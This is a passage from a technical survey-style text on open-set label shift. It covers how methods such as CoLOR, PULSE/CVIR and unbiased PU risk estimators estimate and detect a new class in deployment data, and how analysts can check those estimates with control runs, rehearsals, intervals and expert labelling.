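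| Data | Measure | CoLOR | Classifier | PULSE | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| SUN397 | AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| SUN397 | OSCR | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPRC | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | OSCR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Amazon Reviews | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
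| Amazon Reviews | AUPRC | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Amazon Reviews | OSCR | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

CoLOR's lead is large on SUN397 and much smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, PULSE had a higher OSCR, and a method that never uses deployment data came within 0.01 of CoLOR's AUROC. A method based on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, did far better than any of these on CIFAR-100, with an AUPRC of 0.74. It did not learn from the experiment's training data, so the shift could not bias it, but CLIP's own training images probably included rockets and butterflies. On SUN397, the CLIP-based method's AUPRC was only 0.23.

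Chaudhari and colleagues also ran SUN397 without background shift. The classifier's AUPRC was then 1.00 and CoLOR's was 0.99, so the shift lowered the classifier's AUPRC by 0.46 and CoLOR's by 0.08. This is the clearest evidence that the constraint protects against background shift. PULSE's AUPRC was only 0.20 without the shift, so most of its poor performance on SUN397 must have another cause.

Better features also reduce the effect of the shift. With features from a larger CLIP network, the classifier's AUPRC on shifted SUN397 data rose from 0.54 to 0.87, and CoLOR's rose from 0.91 to 0.95. A team with a strong pretrained network may therefore gain little from switching methods. Training the novelty heads together with the known-class outputs helped with the weaker features, where the heads alone reached an AUPRC of 0.80, but not with the CLIP features, where the heads alone reached 0.97.

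The size of the new class also mattered. On SUN397, CoLOR's advantage was clearest when the new class made up less than 20% of deployment data, and the other methods quickly caught up above 30%. Below 1%, all the other methods failed. Wald and Saria found that every method they tested, including their own, performed poorly below 0.2%, so these methods may still fail in the first days of an outbreak.

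Chaudhari and colleagues checked separability by training a classifier on the true labels, which an analyst would not have in deployment. The Amazon categories did not fully pass this check, but CoLOR still had the best average AUROC and AUPRC on them. When industrial supplies were the new class, however, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. In a simulation with 15% new cases, the researchers turned the direction that marks the new class towards the direction of the background shift. CoLOR's AUROC fell from 0.94 when the two directions were at right angles to 0.69 at 22.5 degrees and 0.29 at about 11 degrees. An AUROC of 0.29 means the detector ranks cases worse than chance, which could send investigators to the wrong patients.

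### Whether the flagged share estimates ν

CoLOR's output includes the fraction of deployment cases it flags, which would equal ν under perfect separability. Wald and Saria used this fraction to estimate ν for CoNoC. This estimate avoided the very large errors that the Elkan–Noto estimator made on the mouse cells, but Elkan–Noto gave the best estimates on the patient records, even though its assumptions did not hold.

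Chaudhari and colleagues do not report how accurately CoLOR estimates ν, but they give the fractions flagged in five SUN397 runs in which about 6% of the photographs were new. The chosen heads flagged 8%, 12%, 14%, 18% and 18% of the held-out deployment data. These heads ranked the photographs well, with AUROCs of at least 0.95, but overstated the number of new ones, often greatly. The heads' targets can't replace the flagged fractions as estimates of ν, since one head that flagged 18% had a target of 25% and another had a target of 5% or less.

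Part of the excess probably comes from the selection rule, which picks the head that flags the most. Background shift adds to it, because known photographs that were rare in training can become common in deployment. With 14% of photographs flagged on average, even a head that caught every new one would have flagged about 8.5% of the known ones, despite a limit of 1% on the training data. Subtracting that 1% as an allowance for false alarms would still leave an estimate of about 13%, more than twice the true share. A hospital that used CoLOR to detect the new class would therefore have to estimate ν in some other way, for instance by testing a random sample of both flagged and unflagged patients.

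## Deciding which individual cases belong to the new class

After a hospital estimates the shares, a doctor still has to decide which patients to isolate. Many methods use a fixed cut-off. They assign a patient to the new class when the classifier's confidence in its top prediction is too low, or when the entropy of its predictions (how evenly they spread probability over the known diseases) is too high. No fixed cut-off of either kind can be right for every value of ν.

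### How ν sets the cut-off

The earlier example with one known disease sorted patients into three bands by score. The last three columns show what fraction of the patients in each band have the new disease as ν changes:

| Score | Known disease | New disease | New if ν = 20% | New if ν = 40% | New if ν = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 16% | 33% | 64% |
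| Low | 20% | 70% | 47% | 70% | 89% |

To make as few mistakes as possible, the doctor should call a band new if more than half of its patients are. That means nobody when ν is below 22%, the low band when ν is between 22% and 57%, and the low and middle bands above that. In general, a case with input x is more likely to be new than known when

f_new(x) / f_known(x) > (1 − ν)/ν,

where f_known is the distribution of the known cases in deployment. The right-hand side is 1 when half of the cases are new, 4 when ν is 20%, and 49 when ν is 2%.

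When ν is 20%, this rule labels nobody as new, although a fifth of the patients are. The doctor could instead flag the 20% of patients with the lowest scores, which gives the right number, but 53% of those flagged would have the known disease. The two rules nearly agree when the classes barely overlap. The choice of rule also depends on how serious each kind of error is. If missing a new case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should isolate anyone whose probability of having the new disease exceeds 1/11, which at ν = 20% includes the middle band. Liu and colleagues account for the seriousness of each error in their classifier, which uses the class probabilities from their density-ratio model.

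The right cut-off also depends on the data. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, tested a rule that labels an image as new when the classifier's confidence is below 95%. In each test, 40% of the images were new. The rule raised accuracy from 59.2% to 88.3% on handwritten digits, but only from 55.9% to 59.5% on pictures of clothing.

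*A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cut-off is hard to set because nobody can estimate the share of unknown cases without prior knowledge. An analyst who can assume an anchor region can estimate ν first and then derive the cut-off from it.

### Why a flexible network calls known cases new

The analyst still needs a score that separates new cases from known ones, and has no labelled new cases to train on. One starting point is the classifier that tells training data from deployment data. If g(x) is its probability that x comes from the training data, and the samples contain n training and m deployment cases, Bayes' rule gives

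P(known | x) = (1 − ν) × (m/n) × g(x)/(1 − g(x)).

In the example, with samples of equal size, a patient in the middle band has an ideal score of 51.3%, which converts to an 84% probability of having the known disease.

The conversion fails when a large network memorises which sample each case came from. The network then pushes every deployment score towards zero, and the formula classifies all those patients as new. Garg and colleagues observed that memorisation takes time. Early in training, the network scores the known cases in the deployment data much higher than the new ones, but the two groups become harder to separate later.

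### Discarding the likely known cases

Garg and colleagues' remedy, the conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR), uses that early ranking to remove likely known cases before the network can memorise them. PULSE uses it to train its second classifier, in these steps:

1. Train the network for a while to separate the known training examples from all the deployment cases.
2. For each deployment case, calculate the loss from labelling it new. The loss is high if the network currently scores the case as known.
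3. Rank the deployment cases by this loss and discard the highest-loss fraction, equal to the estimated known share, 1 − ν.
4. Train for one pass with the training examples as known and the remaining deployment cases as new.
5. Rank all the deployment cases again, including the discarded ones, and repeat until the training error stops falling.

With 1,000 deployment patients and ν estimated at 20%, step 3 discards 800 patients and treats the other 200 as members of the new class for one pass. PULSE re-estimates ν before each ranking. It needs step 1 because the first estimates of ν are often near zero, which would make step 3 discard every patient.

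An error in the estimate of ν changes which patients the network is trained to call new. If the estimate were 30%, the method would keep 300 patients and train the network to call all of them new, though at least 100 have the known disease. If it were 10%, the method would keep only 100 patients, who could all be new, but it would leave out at least half of the 200 new patients.

Overlap between the classes causes errors even when ν is exactly right. In the three-band example with ν at 20%, the method would keep 200 of the 300 patients in the low band, about 107 of whom would have the known disease. It would also discard all 60 new patients in the middle band.

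Garg and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, CVIR finds a classifier that separates the two classes perfectly. The data are two halves of a multivariate normal distribution, pulled apart to leave a gap. The classifier is linear, the amount of data is unlimited, the known share is given, and the starting classifier must be better than guessing. With the provisional set fixed, a small training step cannot increase the loss. Ranking again cannot increase it either, because the method keeps the cases with the lowest loss. The loss therefore converges and its gradient approaches zero. The proof shows that this cannot happen while the classifier still misclassifies cases.

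The proof does not extend to all separable data. CVIR can get stuck with a classifier that does not clearly classify some known cases that CVIR failed to discard. Garg and colleagues suggest that an extra penalty for misclassifying training examples would fix this, but they leave the proof to future work.

The theorem also does not cover networks with more parameters than cases, the ones that memorise. Garg and colleagues studied these in a simulation with 250 training and 250 deployment cases, each described by 1,000 numbers. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier rose and then fell as the classifier memorised the data, while CVIR's stayed fairly stable. Starting CVIR from a partly trained classifier helped it discard more of the known cases.

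### Rewriting the risk

An older approach keeps all the deployment cases and changes the quantity that training minimises. The risk is the average loss a classifier would have on the deployment data if their labels were available. Let ℓ(x, j) be the loss on input x when its true label is j, and let E_j be the average over class j. The risk is then

R = q_1 E_1[ℓ(x, 1)] + … + q_k E_k[ℓ(x, k)] + ν E_new[ℓ(x, new)].

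Nobody can measure the last term directly, but the deployment data are a mixture of all the classes, so it equals E_deploy[ℓ(x, new)] minus the sum of q_j E_j[ℓ(x, new)] over the known classes. Substituting this gives

R = E_deploy[ℓ(x, new)] + Σ_j q_j E_j[ℓ(x, j) − ℓ(x, new)].

The analyst can estimate every average on the right from the training and deployment data. With one known class, the formula is the unbiased PU risk. With several, researchers call the problem learning with augmented classes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues derived the formula for losses that treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2019), and Shu and colleagues extended it to any loss. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) applies the approach to training examples with several candidate labels.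 *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025) makes the same basic assumption about the known classes for methods based on decision trees.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the analyst can also use the rewritten risk to choose a method's settings without deployment labels. PULSE uses the one-class version on held-out data to decide when to end step 1.

An error in ν affects the risk through the known classes' shares, which add up to 1 − ν. If the estimate of q_j is off by e_j, the risk is off by e_j E_j[ℓ(x, j) − ℓ(x, new)], so training puts too much or too little weight on recognising class j.

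The harm from a wrong estimate of the known share depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. With one known class and a loss that counts mistakes, the best classifier for an estimated known share q̂ calls x new when p_deploy(x) is greater than 2q̂ f_1(x). Suppose the classes don't overlap. Where only known cases occur, p_deploy(x) is q f_1(x), where q is the true known share, so the classifier wrongly calls all of them new if q̂ is less than half of q. Where only new cases occur, f_1(x) is zero, so the classifier labels them correctly whatever q̂ is. An overestimate therefore does no harm. If the classes do overlap, an overestimate can make the classifier miss new cases. In experiments on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that overestimating the known share did much less damage than underestimating it.

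The simplest version of the method assumes that the known classes keep their proportions relative to each other. When Shu and colleagues changed those proportions, its accuracy fell rapidly, while the version with a separate q_j for each class stayed accurate. That version needs an estimate of every q_j, which Zhang and colleagues obtain by solving a separate problem for each class. The errors from this approach add up when there are many classes, and both teams tested changes in the proportions with only five known classes.

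### When the estimated risk becomes negative

The estimate of the risk's last term, ν E_new[ℓ(x, new)], can be negative, even though the term itself cannot. A network that memorises might have an average loss of 0.1 when it labels deployment cases new and 5 when it labels training examples new. If 80% of deployment cases belong to known classes, the estimate is 0.1 − 0.8 × 5, or −3.9. Training can keep lowering the estimate by memorising more, without improving the classifier. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still lists this as a problem with the unbiased risk.

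*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) proposes replacing the estimate with zero whenever it is negative. This makes the risk slightly biased, but training can no longer reduce the risk by pushing the estimate below zero. Shu and colleagues leave the risk unchanged and add a penalty when the estimate is negative. They reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 86.5% when they replaced negative values with zero. Replacing with zero is one setting of their penalty, so some of the gain may come from having more settings to choose from.

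In their 2021 experiments, Garg and colleagues compared CVIR with both PU risks. Half of the unlabelled cases were new, and every method in the table received the true share. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Known class and new class | CVIR | Non-negative risk | Unbiased risk | Training-or-deployment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, five kinds of object and the other five | 82.3 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
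| Photographs, cats and dogs | 73.3 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 86.1 |

CVIR leads clearly on the first set of photographs and slightly elsewhere. The methods in the last two columns had one advantage, because Garg and colleagues used true labels to stop their training at the best point. However, both PU risks used a different loss function from CVIR, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. TEDⁿ, which combines CVIR with an estimated share, was about as accurate as CVIR with the true share, scoring between 0.7 points lower and 1.9 points higher.

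### Combining the two classifiers

CVIR gives PULSE a score h(x), the probability that a case belongs to any known class. The original k-way classifier gives a probability g_j(x) for each known class, which is right for the training proportions. To adjust it, PULSE multiplies each g_j(x) by w_j, the estimated share of class j among the known deployment cases divided by its share of the training data. The combined probabilities are

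P(j | x) = h(x) × w_j g_j(x) / [w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_k g_k(x)]

P(new | x) = 1 − h(x).

In the running example, A makes up 62.5% of the known deployment cases and B 37.5%. If the training data was half A and half B, the weights are 1.25 and 0.75. Suppose the k-way classifier gives a patient a 40% probability of A and 60% of B, and h(x) is 70%. Applying the weights gives 0.50 and 0.45, and dividing each by their total gives 52.6% and 47.4%. Multiplying by h(x) gives 36.8% for A and 33.2% for B, leaving 30% for the new disease. The patient is labeled A, although the k-way classifier gave B the higher probability.

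If h(x) were 60%, the probabilities would be 31.6% for A, 28.4% for B and 40% for the new disease. The most probable single label is then "new", even though the patient probably has a known disease. A doctor who only has to decide whether to isolate the patient should use h(x) directly.

These figures are correct only if h(x) is a calibrated probability. In step 4, PULSE gives the known and provisionally new groups equal total weight, whatever ν is. Garg and colleagues expect this to matter little for large networks when the classes are separable. If the classes overlap, h(x) would be calibrated for a population that is half new, even with a perfect set of new examples. To correct for this, the analyst would have to multiply the odds of "known" by (1 − ν)/ν.

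### PULSE's accuracy

Garg and colleagues tested the combined classifier on the problems they used for share estimation, including CIFAR-10 (nine known classes, ν = 21.5%) and CIFAR-100 (85 known classes, ν = 29.8%). The unadapted classifier never reports a new class, and the last five rows are open-set domain adaptation methods. All figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Method | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, new | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, known | CIFAR-100, new |
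|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 86.1 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 63.5 |
| k separate PU classifiers | 83.6 | 79.4 | 98.9 | 36.3 | 22.6 | 99.1 |
| Unadapted classifier | 67.1 | 87.0 | – | 46.6 | 66.4 | – |
| DANCE | 70.4 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 47.3 | 66.4 | 1.2 |
| BODA | 63.1 | 66.2 | 42.0 | 36.1 | 17.7 | 81.6 |
| CMU | 62.1 | 77.9 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 46.0 | 15.5 |
| STA | 57.9 | 69.6 | 14.9 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 34.8 |
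| UAN | 15.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 14.8 |

PULSE had the highest overall accuracy on both datasets, but that figure is lower than its accuracy on known cases and its accuracy on new cases, which is impossible for an average of the two. The most likely explanation is that the "known" column for PULSE leaves out known cases that it called new. If so, the overall figures imply that PULSE correctly labelled about 85% of the known cases on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100. The separate classifiers' CIFAR-100 figures are also inconsistent, since 22.6% and 99.1% would average to about 45% over all cases, not the reported 36.3%.

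The separate PU classifiers find almost every new case because they label a case new whenever all k of them reject it. A known case gets the right label only if its own classifier accepts it, and each classifier learns mostly to reject. On CIFAR-100, a known class makes up 0.8% of the deployment data on average, so "other" is the right answer for more than 99% of cases. If a classifier misses half of its own class, most of the missed cases are labelled new, because the other 84 classifiers usually reject them too. The approach also estimated ν at zero on CIFAR-100, even though it labelled almost every new case as new.

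This tendency does less harm when there are fewer known classes and more new cases. In another CIFAR-10 test, with ν at 58%, the separate classifiers reached 89.9% overall and PULSE reached 83.7%. With ν at 41%, the two methods were almost level, at 87.8% and 87.4%.

The domain adaptation methods probably could have done better. Garg and colleagues ran them with their default settings, since an analyst without deployment labels cannot tune them. Most were less accurate overall than the unadapted classifier. On CIFAR-10, removing the part of UAN that aligns training and deployment data raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 19.6%, and choosing the best cut-off raised it to 33.1%. Similar changes raised DANCE's accuracy from 70.4% to 75.6%. Both methods remained well below PULSE, even with these cut-offs, which cannot be chosen without labels.

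On the other five data sets, PULSE's overall accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points higher than the separate classifiers'. Higher overall accuracy doesn't always mean finding more of the new cases, though. On photographs of skin diseases, PULSE labelled 48.9% of cases correctly and the separate classifiers 46.0%, but PULSE found only 57.7% of the new cases, while the separate classifiers found 89.9%. A clinic that mainly wanted to catch a new disease would have to flag patients at a lower probability than PULSE's default.

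## Checking the estimate before acting on it

Nobody can compare an estimate of ν with the true value while the deployment cases are unlabeled. An analyst can still test the method on data where the answer is known, then pay an expert to label a limited number of deployment cases. The tests on known data should come first because they cost less, and a method that fails them doesn't justify the expert's time.

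### A control run with no new class

The analyst sets aside some labelled examples of the known classes, hides their labels and runs the whole method on them as if they were deployment data. None of them belongs to a new class, so the true ν is zero and the estimate should be close to zero. The samples should be the same size as the real ones, and the analyst has to retrain any classifier that separates training data from deployment data.

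The control data should also contain the known classes in roughly their estimated deployment proportions. In the earlier example with four symptom patterns, the training data are half A and half B. If the control data were also half and half, even the method that pools the known classes would correctly estimate ν as zero. With 62.5% A and 37.5% B, pooling would estimate ν as 25%, and the analyst would know not to use that method.

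Repeating the run on fresh random splits shows how large an estimate chance alone can produce. If deployment contains nothing new and the known classes look the same as before, the real estimate should exceed every estimate from 19 of these control runs only one time in 20. With 99 runs, this false-alarm rate falls to 1%. These rates are approximate because the runs reuse many of the same cases. Control runs can also supply a cut-off for the likelihood-ratio statistic of Liu and colleagues, whose theory does not cover ν = 0.

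If the control estimates are well above zero, the method is counting sampling error or a change in class shares as a new class. More data or a stricter threshold may help. Subtracting the average control estimate from the real one is unreliable because the error at ν = 0 may differ from the error at ν = 20%.

A method that always reports zero would pass this check. Solving a separate problem for each class would probably have passed on CIFAR-100, where it found no photographs from a new class even though 30% were. The control data also come from the same records as the training data, so they don't reflect new scanners or changes in reporting habits. An earlier deployment batch in which experts found nothing new is a harder control, and a large ν there suggests that the known classes now look different.

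### A rehearsal with one class withheld

To test whether the method can detect a new class, the analyst removes one known class from the training data, retrains the classifier, and mixes held-out examples of that class into the control data. Shares of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% cover the range a monitoring team is likely to see. For each share, the analyst records the error in ν and in every known share, including whether each estimate is too high or too low, then repeats the test with another class. Sanderson and Scott withheld only the largest class of each data set, so their experiments provide little evidence of how the results vary from class to class.

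The rehearsal also helps interpret a low estimate. Suppose one control run in 20 gives an estimate above 6%, and only three in ten rehearsals with a true new-class share of 5% do. Then an estimate below 6% on the deployment data doesn't rule out a new class with a 5% share.

In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran rehearsals of this kind on three collections of plankton images. They withheld some categories and built mock samples of 500 images, including sets in which the withheld categories made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the images. The classifier put most bivalves with the gastropods, so a sample with many bivalves would look like an increase in gastropods. A rehearsal can therefore show which known class's estimated share is unreliable.

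Their results also show why a rehearsal should measure errors in the shares as well as how well the method detects new cases. On images from one instrument, they set a confidence cut-off meant to reject 95% of the withheld categories. It also rejected so many known organisms that the known shares were too low by about 70 percentage points in total. Half the sum of the absolute errors in all the shares averaged 0.70, compared with 0.12 when they chose the cut-off to make that error small.

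The tuned cut-off did not always work well under new conditions. Chen and colleagues also drew mock samples that kept the natural mix of images in each part of the data. Withheld categories made up 10% of the tuning samples but 71% of the test samples, on which the tuned cut-off worked poorly. Bubbles and fibres caused a similar problem, because the tuning samples contained none when unknown images were present. When this debris made up 40% of a test sample, the tuned cut-off had an error of 0.043, compared with 0.032 for the best ordinary detection cut-off.

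Rehearsals may make a method look more accurate than it will be on a real new class. Experts have already learned to tell the known classes apart, but a new class may have escaped notice because it resembles one of them. Suppose the true ν is 20% and 40% of known cases score above Best Bin Estimation's threshold. If 2% of a withheld class also scores above it, the method would estimate ν as 19%. If 20% of the real new class does, the estimate would be only 10%.

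Withholding a known class can be an even easier test when the features come from a pretrained network that has already seen that class. The analyst should therefore report the worst result as well as the average, and try withholding a subtype, such as one strain of influenza, while keeping closely related subtypes in the training data.

### Intervals and a second estimator

A bootstrap interval shows how much the estimate depends on which cases were sampled. The analyst redraws the held-out training and deployment cases at random, with replacement, recalculates ν, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Sanderson and Scott used a related version that smooths the ROC curve. Their 95% intervals contained the true share 97.2% of the time on data with three or more classes and 94.7% on data with two. On thyroid data with only 109 training and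 33 test cases, they contained it 81.8% of the time.

Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, point out that outbreaks make people's health correlated. Ten patients from one household provide less information than ten unrelated patients, so an ordinary bootstrap interval would be too narrow. One way to allow for this is to resample whole households or hospital wards instead of single patients.

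Ziegler and Czyż also turn the confusion-matrix correction into a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible shares instead of a single estimate. In one simulation, the classifier could hardly tell two of three classes apart. The confusion-matrix method returned a negative share, while the Bayesian model gave wide intervals for the shares of those two classes and estimated only their sum precisely. An analyst who sees this pattern should report the two classes together. The model assumes that every class is known, so its intervals do not account for a new one.

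Intervals of this kind don't account for the possibility that the method's assumption is false, so the analyst should also run an estimator that makes a different assumption. An analyst who used PULSE could add the density-ratio method of Liu and colleagues. If PULSE's estimate is much lower, the new class may overlap with the known classes even at the highest scores, or the density-ratio model may be wrong. The most informative patients to test next are those whom only one method assigns to the new class.

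Closed-set estimators all assume that ν is zero, so agreement between them is not evidence that it is. They can also disagree when the assumption holds. On 150 breast tumour samples, 30% of them malignant, Ziegler and Czyż estimated the malignant share at 28% with EM and 34% by counting predicted labels.

Two methods that agree on ν may still disagree on the shares of the known classes, as PULSE and the density-ratio method did in the test on mobile phones. Since both methods assume that the known classes look the same as in training, a new scanner could make both estimates wrong at once.

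### How many cases experts need to label

Labels for a random sample of deployment cases give limits on ν without any assumption about what the classes look like. The chance of finding at least one new case among n random ones is 1 − (1 − ν)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the analyst needs:

| True ν | Random cases to label |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

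The same formula gives an upper limit on ν when the experts find no cases of the new class. If they check 300 random cases and find none, ν is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a larger share would produce at least one new case in more than 95% of such samples.

Measuring ν takes more labels than detecting it. In the running example, about 60 of 300 random patients would have the new disease, and the 95% interval for ν would run from about 16% to 25%. If ν were 2%, about six of the 300 would have it, and the interval would be about 0.7% to 4.3%.

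Labelling only the cases that a detector flags is a much faster way to confirm that a new class exists. If half of the flagged cases are new, labelling five of them gives a 97% chance of finding at least one, even when ν is 2%. But you can't tell from those labels how many new cases the detector missed. Suppose it flags 15% of patients and four-fifths of them have the new disease. Then ν is at least 12%, but it could be 13% or 40%.

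The analyst can combine the two approaches by drawing random samples from both groups and weighting each group's result by the group's size. If ν is 20% in this example, the other eight points come from the unflagged patients. Labelling 300 patients sampled from the whole population would give a margin of about 4.5 points. Labelling 60 flagged and 240 unflagged patients instead would reduce the margin to 3.5 points. The unflagged group gets most of the labels because most of the uncertainty is there.

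This arithmetic assumes that the experts recognise new cases. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) asked 18 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions, some of which belonged to none of the eight listed diagnoses. The dermatologists recognised only 26% of these as outside the list. At that rate, a 95% chance of detecting a new class that makes up 2% of cases would require 575 random cases instead of 149, and finding no new cases in 300 would limit ν only to about 3.8%.

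The dermatologists had only images, and a biopsy or laboratory test may be much more accurate. The measured accuracy of a system also depends on which test it is compared against. *Validation of expert system enhanced deep learning algorithm for automated screening* describes a chest X-ray system trained entirely on data from before COVID-19. Its sensitivity for COVID-19 ranged from 66% to 90%, depending on whether the correct diagnosis was taken from a PCR test or a radiologist's opinion.

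### Real classifiers with classes missing from training

In one of the largest documented cases, the skin-lesion study of Combalia and colleagues, 64 teams built classifiers from 25,331 training images of eight diagnoses and tested them on 8,238 images. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the test images, about a quarter, belonged to an unknown category. These images showed conditions such as scars, eczema and psoriasis. The teams knew that such images would appear and had a "not trained" label for them, but the 25 best algorithms applied it correctly to only 11% of them on average. The algorithms classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, including 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many of the unlisted conditions.

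The effect on the class shares would have been large. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports 975 true basal cell carcinomas in the test set. Applying the average error rates to the class sizes gives about 1,760 images labelled basal cell carcinoma, about 660 of them from the unlisted conditions. Counting the "not trained" labels would put ν at about 5%, when the true figure was 25%. Nearly half of the images labelled "not trained" would show one of the eight listed diagnoses.

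The best-performing team collected its own images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes to stand in for the unlisted conditions. The top algorithm still recognised only 1.6% of them. This is a reason for caution about relying on reference outliers, although the team used them to train a classifier and not to estimate a share.

Hospitals use a classifier that identifies brain tumours from DNA methylation, chemical marks that differ between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 clinical samples that a deployed classifier had given false results for and whose tumour types were absent from the training data. Their detector separated these samples well from tumours of types in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.976. They chose the samples because the classifier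 had failed on them, so the study cannot show how common such tumours are.

The share of tumours that the classifier leaves unclassified does not measure ν either. In *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, a study of 240 childhood tumours, 78% received a high score, 17% a lower one and 5% no class. Some low scores may come from new tumour types, but *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* notes that normal cells in a sample can also dilute the tumour's signal. The classifier can also give an unfamiliar tumour a confident but wrong answer, as the 33 samples show.

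Plankton researchers routinely face this problem because their cameras photograph species and particles that nobody has labelled. *MorphoCluster* (2020) warns that a classifier with fixed classes is forced to assign such objects to known classes, where they "disappear". In the largest of the three collections that Chen and colleagues used (63,074 images), the classifier was 96% accurate on known categories but gave half of the unknown images a confidence of at least 90%.

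None of these studies tests PULSE, the density-ratio method or any other estimator of ν described here on a new class that arose naturally. The plankton samples are artificial mixtures, and the organisers of the skin-lesion challenge chose which conditions to leave out. The respiratory outbreak of 2014 did arise naturally, but ILI Tracker did not estimate the new disease's share.

### Reporting the result

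A single set of shares hides the choice of assumption, so the report should show the estimates with and without a new class side by side. For the running example, it might look like this, with three levels of classifier output in the second row and the four symptom patterns in the third:

| Method | A | B | New class | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set estimate | 52.9% | 47.1% | 0% | A and B look as they did in training, and there is no new class |
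| Limits from classifier outputs | at most 53.1% | at most 53.8% | at least 2.4% | A and B look as they did in training |
| Anchor-region estimate | 50% | 30% | 20% | The same, and A and B each have a symptom pattern that no other class produces |
| 300 random expert labels | 44–56% | 25–35% | 16–25% | The sample is random and the experts recognise new cases |

The first three rows leave out sampling error, which a real report should include. In the second row, A and B cannot both reach their limits, because together they can make up at most 97.6% of patients. The lower bound of 2.4% is far below the true 20%, but it relies on the fewest assumptions of the three estimates made without deployment labels. The report should also give the control runs' false-alarm threshold and the worst rehearsal result.

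A team can decide in advance when to stop publishing closed-set estimates. For the confusion-matrix method, a new class can change a known share by at most ν times the largest absolute value in C⁻¹, which is about 1.29 in the running example. If experts find nothing new in 300 random cases, ν is below about 1%, so either share could shift by at most 1.3 points. A hospital that can tolerate a three-point error could keep using the closed-set figures as long as the upper limit on ν stays below 2.3%.

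If the estimate of ν rises above the control threshold, the hospital should suspend the closed-set estimates without waiting for experts to label cases. The cause may be a new disease or a change in how the known diseases look, but the confusion matrix gives wrong shares either way. If the experts then confirm a new disease, the cases they found by random sampling can serve as its first training examples. With enough of them, the new disease becomes class k+1 in an ordinary closed-set estimate. Cases found only because a detector flagged them are less suitable, since they leave out the patients who look most like those with known diseases.
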